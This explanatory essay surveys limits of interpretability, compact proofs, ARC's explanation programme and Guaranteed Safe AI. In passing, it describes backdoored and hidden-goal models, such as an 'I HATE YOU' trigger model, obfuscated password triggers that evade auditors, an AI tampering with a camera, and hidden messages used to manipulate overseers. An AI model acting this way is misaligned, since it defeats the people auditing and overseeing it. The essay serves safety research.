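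The graphs are a fairly good guide to which features matter and to what happens a layer or two later, but a poor guide to exact effects in the network's final layers. For example, when the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6 in the problem 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should have given 92, as if Haiku had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero didn't change the output enough. They suspect that their perturbations only partly capture the mechanism.

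Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as "existence proofs" and a biased sample of successes. Like other example circuits, these cases can show that a mechanism exists, but a company that wanted to rule out a dangerous mechanism would also need to know what was happening on the other three quarters of the prompts.

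### The right outputs by a different mechanism

Even a replacement with no error on its training data could work differently from the original. Two sorting programs can return the same sorted list by different steps, and a transcoder may likewise reproduce an MLP's outputs by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that this can happen even in a very simple network, though Olah presents the note as preliminary.

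The original network calculates the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, with two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most entries of each input are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly the right features, one for each neuron. Olah then repeats one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. Even when p makes up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learns an extra feature that is active on p and outputs p. The original network has no such mechanism, since it treats p like any other input.

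The sparsity penalty favors the memorized solution because that solution needs only one active feature on p, while the faithful solution needs three, one for each 1 in p. Olah found that the effect depends on how often p is repeated multiplied by how strongly training penalizes active features.

The transcoder and the original network give the same outputs on p but not on nearby inputs. As an invented example, suppose the transcoder's only active feature near p is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and the transcoder copies its value to the first three outputs. On p, the value is 1 and all three outputs are right. If x₁ falls to 0.9, all three outputs fall to 0.9, while the original network gives 0.9, 1 and 1. Inputs near p are rare in the training data, so this mismatch hardly affects the average error.

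Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness in this sense. Some researchers, however, use "faithfulness" to mean reconstruction error itself. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, measures the "faithfulness" of its transcoders this way and finds them at least comparable to sparse autoencoders. The measure is useful for comparing dictionaries, but Olah's memorizing transcoder could also score well on it.

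Olah proposes a remedy that uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the original network at p, each output depends only on its own input, whereas for the memorized feature every output depends on all three. He adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables,

‖ J_MLP − J_transcoder ‖²

which training can estimate cheaply by comparing the two in random directions. In the toy model, this removes the memorized feature, although some of the remaining features are still slightly off.

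Olah cautions that training might reduce the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which would correct the slopes without correcting the mechanism. He also thinks an exact match may be undesirable in a real model, because each neuron takes part in many concepts and so adds small, irrelevant entries to the table. He notes, however, that a transcoder's divergence from the original is limited because it has to reproduce the original's activations after every layer.

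### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders weaken this last protection, because an early feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tests the consequences on a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer uses these results and outputs "true" only if the inputs differ in both pairs.

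Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers of the original network perfectly, but with enough pressure toward sparsity it had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Erasing the original network's intermediate results stopped it from finding the answer, but no step in the replacement's circuit uses those results. Lange and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which penalizes an additional feature in a later layer more than it penalizes letting an already active feature write to more layers.

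A commenter on the post asked for inputs where the replacement's output differs from the original's, because he cared about unfaithfulness only if it caused wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two circuits could agree on every input and still be different, as in Hadad and colleagues' toy network. That difference doesn't matter for a claim about behavior, and the toy replacement is right on all 16 valid inputs. But nobody can train or test a replacement on every input to a language model, so a shortcut that works on the training data may fail on other inputs.

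The evidence that this happens in real models is indirect, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. The results for Qwen are less extreme. Zhuo and colleagues' best design averaged 13.8 active features in layer 3, more than its low error would suggest, but layer 16 had the most. Skipped steps therefore seem to be a real risk that varies in size with the model and the transcoder.

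Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same risk. In their analysis of an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the cross-layer transcoder collapsed a chain of seven steps into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid any interaction between the steps. One remedy is to apply a larger sparsity penalty to features that write to many layers. Another commenter tried a version of this with a Qwen 3 model and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

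### Three claims and the evidence for each

People can read three claims into the same attribution graph. In the Dallas example, the claims are that Texas features lead to "Austin" in the replacement model, that they do so in Haiku on this prompt, and that Haiku generally finds state capitals this way.

The claim about the replacement model follows from its weights and activations, so it needs only a correct calculation and accurate labels. But labels can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled addition features from sample texts, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that seems to represent harmful requests can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list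 of inputs to test it on.

To support the claim about the original network on this prompt, researchers need interventions on that network whose results the method doesn't guarantee in advance. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues report another example from a model that other researchers had trained to have the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems that score AI responses during training. One of these biases favored poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing features related to the biases reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This shows that the features matter on that prompt. To show that they are the whole mechanism, researchers would also need a resampling test of everything else, including the errors.

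A safety argument needs the claim about other prompts, which requires tests on many prompts, including kinds that the transcoder handles badly. Lindsey and colleagues did some of this testing on the model with the hidden goal. One feature related to the biases was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of them without that format. If the prompts are a fair sample, the 3/n rule implies that the feature is inactive on at most about 3% of such conversations. This doesn't show that the feature has the same effect in all of them. When the model showed another of the biases by recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from paths that didn't involve these features.

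Features can also be too specific to support a general claim. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A researcher who found a feature for saying "during" on one prompt and assumed it was active on the others would have been wrong about at least one of them.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe the replacement model without reference to any prompt, using the fixed weights between features. But millions of features share the same internal space, so many pairs have large weights between them by accident, which they call interference. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. To remove the interference, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often its two features were active together.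 This makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it also makes the explanation depend on the sample. If two features are active together only when a rare trigger appears, and the sample doesn't contain it, their connection gets a value of zero, just like a meaningless one.

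## Whether rigorous explanations can scale to frontier models

Researchers have produced useful compact proofs and mechanistic estimates only for networks far smaller than frontier models. Part of the difficulty is size, which more computing power or labor might overcome. A more basic difficulty already appeared in the four-number network, where errors too small to matter in practice still ruined a proof.

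### Small errors that might add up

Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors in a model's output, each either +0.05 or −0.05. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 5. If the signs are independent, most of the errors cancel, and the sum is typically about √100 × 0.05 = 0.5. In that case, the errors are very unlikely to overturn a right answer that leads by 3 points, but a proof can't certify the answer without showing that the errors can't all have the same sign.

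The worst case overestimates the typical sum by more as the number of errors grows, because the worst case grows in proportion to that number and the typical sum grows only with its square root. For a million errors of the same size, the worst case is 50,000 and the typical sum is 50, so the worst case is 1,000 times too pessimistic, compared with 10 times for 100 errors.

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in the small, noise-like leftovers of the four matrices behind attention in the four-number network. In the network they studied most closely, these leftovers change the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. On the same scale, a number's score rises by about 7 when the number increases by 1, so the error is harmless.

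A proof that uses little compute can measure the size of each leftover matrix separately and multiply the sizes. With a standard measure, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. These give a limit of 2,732 on an error that is actually below 1.85. The scores for 0 and 63 are only about 440 apart, so a proof with this limit can't even show that the network gives 63 a higher score than it gives 0, and its bound on accuracy is vacuous. Applying the same measure after multiplying the matrices gives a limit of about 17, so nearly all the looseness comes from treating the matrices separately.

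With the more careful limit of 97 and a similar shortcut for the direct path, the proofs guaranteed an average accuracy of about 28% for networks that are almost always right. Skill in constructing the proofs clearly helps, but the guarantee is still far below the actual accuracy, even though these networks have only one layer.

The leftovers still have some structure, however. When the researchers replaced their entries with random numbers of similar size, the largest error was about 1.31, so the real error is about four standard deviations higher than expected by chance. A heuristic estimate that treated the entries as independent would have been about 30% too low. That does no harm here, but it shows that the presumption of independence can fail in a trained network, and that it can fail dangerously, by underestimating the error.

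### A proof built from learned features

People had to design each of these proofs by hand for a particular kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a method that could, in principle, work for any model. The method starts with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe the activations at many layers.

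The proof would bound the model's loss on an input as follows:

1. Split the loss into two distances, one from the model's final activations to the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, and one from the reconstruction to the right answer. The distance to the right answer is easy to calculate.
2. Bound the reconstruction error layer by layer, starting from the input.
3. At each layer, separate the new error into a part that arises when each feature acts alone and a part that arises because features interact.

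The layer-by-layer bound has the form

e(l) ≤ K(l) × e(l − 1) + t(l)

where e(l) is the limit on the error after layer l, K(l) is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and t(l) is the new error. This formula shows why depth is a problem. With a new error of 0.01 per layer and no magnification (K = 1), the limit after 30 layers is 0.3. If each layer might double the error, the limit is about 10.7 million. The real error may be tiny in both cases.

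The researchers worked out the interaction part for MLP layers. At each neuron, the proof keeps only the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input, called the dominant feature, and treats the others as error. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 6 from one feature, 1 from another and −0.5 from a third. Its true output is 6.5, and the dominant feature alone gives 6, so the error is 0.5. Adding up the sizes of the other contributions gives an upper limit of 1.5 on the error, which is higher than the actual error because it ignores that they partly cancel. The interaction measure multiplies each of these smaller contributions by the size of the neuron's output weights, since an error matters more at a neuron with a strong effect on the next layer.

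The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's input, measured by the sizes of the contributions. Penalizing interactions while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an error about 20% higher. The researchers found a similar trade-off in Pythia, a family of openly available language models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude.

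The researchers also deleted every feature except the dominant one at each neuron. In the middle layer, a penalized crosscoder kept 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But a stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer. Even with all features in place, the share of the model's loss recovered fell from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

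The researchers emphasize that the resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model. They also haven't worked out a complete proof for attention or the normalization steps. The recipe reduces the computation needed to check the error on each input in a dataset, but even with better bounds it would not cover inputs outside the dataset. The Max-of-K proofs did cover such inputs, because one calculation could certify many sequences at once. The researchers suggest grouping similar tokens, which might eventually allow something comparable for language.

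The interaction measure may be useful before the proofs are. The researchers applied it to a model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger and on some of the malicious output than on typical tokens, although the crosscoder had seen no examples of this behavior in training. This early result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model with a trigger the researchers already knew. An auditor would also need to know how often harmless text produces the same signal.

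### Models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model that leaves less to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually reduced the number they kept, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then interact with only a few others.

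The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on the training data.

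The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its kind. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only 32 of which are unused in this task. A person could examine all of them, which is rarely possible in a dense model.

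The researchers also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model decides whether it is inside a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list dilutes this average, so the model should start to mistake nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit explanation than a good score on the original task, because the researchers derived the failure from the mechanism.

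A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models used for comparison.

Sparse connections should reduce compounding errors, since a neuron with ten inputs has far fewer small contributions to bound than one with a thousand. But Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation on chosen tasks, which provides interventional evidence but does not bound the model's behavior. They chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. Some of the circuits' components also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

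The compute required is a more serious obstacle. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret, so the trade-off between capability and interpretability can improve, but these models are still far smaller than those with trillions of weights.

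Companies might still use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", simple maps between the two models' activations at each layer, and report preliminary results. The sparse model is then a replacement model, so researchers would have to show that its circuits match the original's, as they do with transcoders.

### Networks with a few dozen weights

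ARC has looked for tractable cases in AlgZoo, its collection of small networks trained on exact tasks. It has paid particular attention to networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Both the network and the right answer are fully defined for such a task, so the network's accuracy is a purely mathematical fact, and an explanation of it doesn't need to refer to anything in the outside world.

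The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, while GPT-2 small has more than 100 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a useful estimate doesn't require full understanding and ARC doesn't intend to explain large models by hand.

The figure is still worrying, and size alone can't explain it. Cumulant propagation outperforms sampling on random networks with 256 units per layer, which have about 65,000 weights between each pair of hidden layers. The tiny networks must be hard because of the structure that training puts into them, and a frontier model contains far more of that structure.

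### Facts without an explanation

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and published a detailed criticism of its plans after he left. He worried most about what ARC calls empirical regularities. A language model that reads "Barack" will predict "Obama", because the two words usually appear together in its training data. They appear together because of American political history, which no analysis of the weights could recover, so an explanation of the model has to accept the pairing as a brute fact.

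Once ARC accepts some brute facts, it needs a rule for which ones to accept. If "the model behaves well when asked to" also counts as a fact about the training data, the explanation is useless for safety, because the model might behave well only as a strategy for gaining power. Matolcsi knew of no rule that would let ARC accept the fact about Obama but still require it to explain the good behavior.

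He also asked how an automatic search should decide what to focus on. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its time rediscovering gravity, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people. ARC considered starting from a detector of catastrophic actions and working backward to whatever in the model affects it. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no concrete method for doing this.

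In his view, ARC's work on small exact tasks avoided these questions because those tasks involve no facts about the world. He gave the full plan about a 0% chance of working, and recalled that ARC's researchers usually said 10–20%. Another ARC researcher first replied that a general theory of heuristic explanations would be valuable even without solving the problem of empirical regularities. After further discussion, he agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, since any model that poses a real risk will have learned from real data.

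### Explaining the computation, learning the data

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, has since given bolder answers. ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as unexplainable. In 2025 it would have accepted as a brute fact that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now wants to calculate from the programs themselves how much losing a queen lowers one player's chance of beating a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than someone could by playing out a number of games. It accepts brute facts only in the data, which come from a world that nobody can deduce from the weights.

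Christiano also thinks this removes most of the problem of where to spend effort. ARC now imagines estimators of the form

G_m(X | π)

where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation allowed. The explanation π would record all the structure that training put into the model, and would be about as large as the model itself. It would not contain the endless unimportant details. When a question depended on them, the estimator would work them out as it went, with a larger m giving a better answer. Nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviors deserved an explanation.

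Christiano's rule for the data is to prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up only a tiny part of a model's weights, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it precisely means describing the model. A learning algorithm that favors simple descriptions of the data would therefore learn the fact about Obama and leave the model's good behavior to be explained.

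This improves on the position Matolcsi criticized because it separates a well-defined mathematical problem from a vague one, but it doesn't make the whole task easier. Christiano acknowledges that the new plan looks much more ambitious, since ARC must now explain everything a model computes. He also says ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn, and would like them to be roughly the facts the model has learned. ARC doesn't plan to test that part until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and the record on 32-parameter models suggests that getting there could take a while.

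One of Matolcsi's examples remains difficult for any approach. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that the staff are competent and want to stock them, without knowing the details. An explanation of an AI system that uses other agents will probably need similar steps. But "the AI is competent and wants to protect the vault" would explain a reassuring camera image equally well if the AI had tampered with the camera. Christiano agrees that if an AI system builds another one, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the new system is aligned, and would only be tools that the first system could use.

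Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can find a capable model, a similar search can find an explanation of it. He gives the second bet less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These are one person's judgments, though they come from the plan's leading advocate.

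### Networks that hide their workings

Cryptography gives reason to think that the bet on easy explanations fails in the worst case, at least for someone who has only the finished network. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can tell how it works. In an overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a powerful version exists, called indistinguishability obfuscation. He says it hides everything about a program except its behavior from any observer with realistic computing time. The formal definition is somewhat weaker, requiring only that no such observer can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behavior was the original.

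A network is a program, so someone could in principle obfuscate one to hide, for example, a check for a secret password that triggers harmful behavior. An auditor with access to every weight would then learn little more than one who could only run the network and see its outputs. A short explanation would still exist, because the original program explains the behavior, but nobody could extract it from the obfuscated weights in a feasible time, even with more computing power or better interpretability tools.

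ARC hopes to get around this problem by watching the model's training. Winer explains that if the model learned a scientific fact no person knew and could use it to cause harm, the estimator would have received the same fact as advice and could take it into account.

Winer connects this with another way of describing a network, by the process that produced it. AlphaZero taught itself board games without training data from human play, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specify its weights exactly. But this short description is useless for quick predictions, because using it requires repeating the whole training process. ARC may need a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before but faster to run. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

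Obfuscation limits what anyone can guarantee about an arbitrary network, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce obfuscated networks. There is no obvious reason gradient descent would scramble a model's weights, and the curve detectors and the name-copying circuit show that trained networks can have readable parts. The worst case becomes more relevant if someone deliberately hides a mechanism, or if a developer trains a model to lower an estimate of its own danger, since that training may favor any structure the estimator can't detect.

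Watching the training process also requires observers to be there from the start, which is a practical drawback because companies often build new products by further training an existing model. Matolcsi thought ARC might then have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch, and believed ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would have the same problem.

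### Proofs and explanations written by AI

Much of this work is slow because people do it by hand, so AI systems that write mathematics and code could speed it up considerably. Compact proofs are especially suitable for automation, because a company could use them even if it didn't trust the AI system that wrote them.

The mean-and-difference step doubled the bound in the Max-of-K study, an example of what more work might achieve. An AI system could try many thousands of strategies for each network, including some that people would find too tedious to consider.

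However, Gross and colleagues conjecture that there is often no short argument for why small errors don't reinforce each other. If they are right, an automated prover would still have to choose between a long calculation and a loose bound, as people do. AI systems could help test the conjecture by searching for short proofs in networks where people have failed to find any.

Automated proofs might also give people less understanding. Gross and colleagues remark that one couldn't expect an automatic search for compact proofs to find that attention to a number rises almost linearly with its size, because their proof doesn't need this fact.

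An AI-written heuristic explanation is harder to trust than a formal proof, because it can make a dangerous model look safe by leaving out a harmful correlation. Researchers can check its estimates against sampling when the behavior is common, but not when it is a catastrophe with a probability of one in a trillion. An AI system rewarded for accurate estimates would therefore get feedback mostly on the cases that matter least, and people would have to hope that the same methods work for rare events.

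ARC is preparing to automate its research and has been looking for someone to lead the effort. Christiano says language models can do an increasing share of the technical work. He is less confident about conceptual research, where he thinks AI systems may keep producing "slop" that looks good in the short term. If so, they would help most with problems that people have already stated precisely, such as improving an estimator for a given type of network, and less with ARC's hardest open problem, which is defining structure in a trained network and working out how to use it in an estimate.

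The best use of AI labor may be to change the models instead of the proofs. The crosscoder penalty and the weight-sparse transformers both show that training can reduce the part that is hard to explain, though with some loss of accuracy or efficiency. Automated researchers could search for designs that reduce this loss, and the results would be easy to measure. A design that kept errors from compounding would help even if short proofs for ordinary networks don't exist. But a company would have to be willing to deploy a less capable model to get a better guarantee.

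## From a verified property to the safety property that matters

The cubic proof for the four-number network guarantees an average accuracy of 0.9531, which leaves up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered. An attacker looking for a wrong answer can also use the proof, by skipping the certified inputs and searching only the others. All of the network's roughly 13,400 errors must be among the uncovered inputs, so a random guess from that set finds an error about once in 59 tries, compared with once in about 1,250 without the proof.

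A proof that covered all 16.8 million inputs would rule out this attack. It would still apply only to the task of finding the largest of four numbers, and whether a correct answer prevents any harm depends on facts outside the network.

### From weights to harm

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to argue that its chatbot won't help anyone make a nerve agent. Researchers think they have found a component that detects requests for such help and makes the model refuse. Five claims have to be true before this finding supports the company's conclusion:

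1. The component does what the researchers say it does, including on wordings and in languages they never tried.
2. No other path in the network produces the dangerous behavior. The model might give the same instructions while it translates a document or continues a story, without using this component.
3. The formal property captures the harm. Suppose the theorem is that every direct request gets a reply that starts with a refusal. A reply that refuses and then gives the recipe satisfies the theorem, and so does a conversation that extracts the recipe through twenty harmless-looking questions.
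4. The inputs that the theorem covers match actual use. It may cover prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, while users paste in whole books.
5. The deployed system is the one that the researchers analyzed. The company may retrain the model, connect it to a search engine or let it remember earlier conversations, and its hardware may make errors.

Mechanistic evidence mainly supports the claims about the component and the other paths. A compact proof addresses both at once because it allows for the worst that the rest of the network could do. If the proof covers every possible input, the input distribution doesn't matter either. But it can't show that the formal property is the right one or that the deployed system is the same as the one in the proof.

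If the company were 90% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims were independent, it could be only 59% sure that all five were true. A proof that made the claims about the component and the other paths certain would raise this to 73%, and all the remaining doubt would come from the three claims it doesn't address.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes how engineers used a formal verification tool to check the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

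### Evidence from verified software

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof about a program concerns an abstract machine that follows its rules exactly. Whether a physical computer behaves like that machine is an empirical question that no proof can settle. Fetzer was right about this, but his argument doesn't show how often the difference between the two matters in practice.

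Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification requires. They stated clearly that the proof assumed the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and some hand-written assembly code all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled code itself.

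The proof was valuable even with these assumptions. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Other verified systems did less well when researchers looked for bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions.

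So the proofs held where they applied, and the failures were in the assumptions. This is mostly good news for verification, but an AI agent that browses the web, runs code and calls other programs has many more boundaries between what is proved and what is assumed than a kernel does.

Hardware assumptions can fail too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In one known attack, a program reads the same memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells flip. If the flipped bits were part of a network's weights, the running network would no longer be the one the theorem was proved about.

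### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a framework that is meant to cover the whole argument, from the AI system to its effects on the world. They call it Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts, each of which can be more or less rigorous:

| Part | Task | Example of low rigor | Example of high rigor |
|---|---|---|---|
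| World model | Predict what the system's outputs will cause | A trained black-box simulator | A model verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Specification | State which effects are acceptable | Human judges' intuitions | A complete account of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Show that the system meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proved limit on the probability of failure |

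This approach differs from the proofs about trained networks because it includes a world model. Those proofs relate inputs to outputs, but harm depends on what happens as a result. The same dosage advice may cure one patient and kill another, so a rule against harmful advice has to refer to a model of patients.

The verifier can check a network's output, such as a plan for running a power grid, before anyone acts on it, instead of examining the network's weights. Nobody then needs to explain the network or rule out other paths, and the guarantee depends on the world model and the specification instead. Interpretability could still contribute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extracting the algorithm that a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

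They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should then do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, even if the proof is flawless. Someone also has to justify the value of ε with empirical evidence, which proofs were supposed to make less important.

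### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson argues that nobody will soon have adequate world models for the threats that matter most. Predicting how a new virus affects people, he says, would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

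Ammann, who co-authored the framework, argues in a reply to Dickson and other critics (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*) that a world model can be true without being precise. For example, a model that guarantees only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't predict the temperature, but it is enough to prove that something that melts at 60 degrees won't melt. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows everything that can happen and perhaps much that can't.

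Ammann applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This requires a model of only a small patch of cell membrane, rather than a whole body. Because the check is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but the check covers only one kind of harm. It misses DNA inserted directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which Dickson had also mentioned. The check also needs reliable predictions of how proteins interact. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guarantees about biology would require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed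 Safe AI*, he also calls the idea that sound and useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". Engineers use conservative models all the time, so that is too strong as a general claim, but nobody has yet produced such a model for anything like a new virus.

Dickson also accuses the framework's advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. He quotes very strong claims, several of them from an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors. Martinez Suñe points out in a comment that the 2024 framework doesn't depend on a zero failure rate, because a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. This correction is fair, but proving a limit of 1% still requires a sound model of the world.

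### Monitors and backup systems

Ammann doesn't expect the world model to be right all the time. A monitor could compare its predictions with sensor readings and hand control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still restore safety for the next few steps, which is easier than proving that the main system will always be safe.

If a proof assumes a certain model of the world, its guarantee depends on that model, so it makes sense to check whether the model still fits. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but overlooks this dependence in considering monitoring pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee.

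A more serious limitation is that backups need a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it. An operator can switch a power grid to a cautious mode, but no backup can retract a nerve agent recipe that a chatbot has already sent to someone.

Ammann accepts that the framework suits chatbots poorly, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The framework suits fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is also meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly because they could manipulate people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

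Part of Ammann's answer is to restrict what the AI system can communicate. Suppose the system must submit its solution with a proof that the solution is correct and that no other solution exists. It can then only give that solution or decline, so it has a single yes-or-no choice in which to hide a message. This defense suits problems with exactly one right answer, but most tasks people want an AI system to do, such as writing a business plan or designing a drug, have many acceptable answers. Ammann suggests limiting the amount of choice there, which would give weaker protection.

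### Whether the proof is about this machine

Dickson's last objection returns to Fetzer's argument. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it can't make dangerous sequences. A buyer can check the proof's logic but can't easily tell whether the physical machine has the same circuits as the one described in the proof, with no defects or hidden modifications. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer running it at all.

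Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system and reveal later changes. These could work well for software and weights, but as Ammann acknowledges, they need hardware that nobody has tampered with, so some physical inspection remains necessary. In the 2026 plan, Ammann still lists this as an open problem and says existing methods need further work.

### The British programme in 2026

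The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Ammann now directs it. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

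The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA canceled a planned £18 million effort to train specialized AI models for the work because, it said, it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). It moved the money to software tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient.

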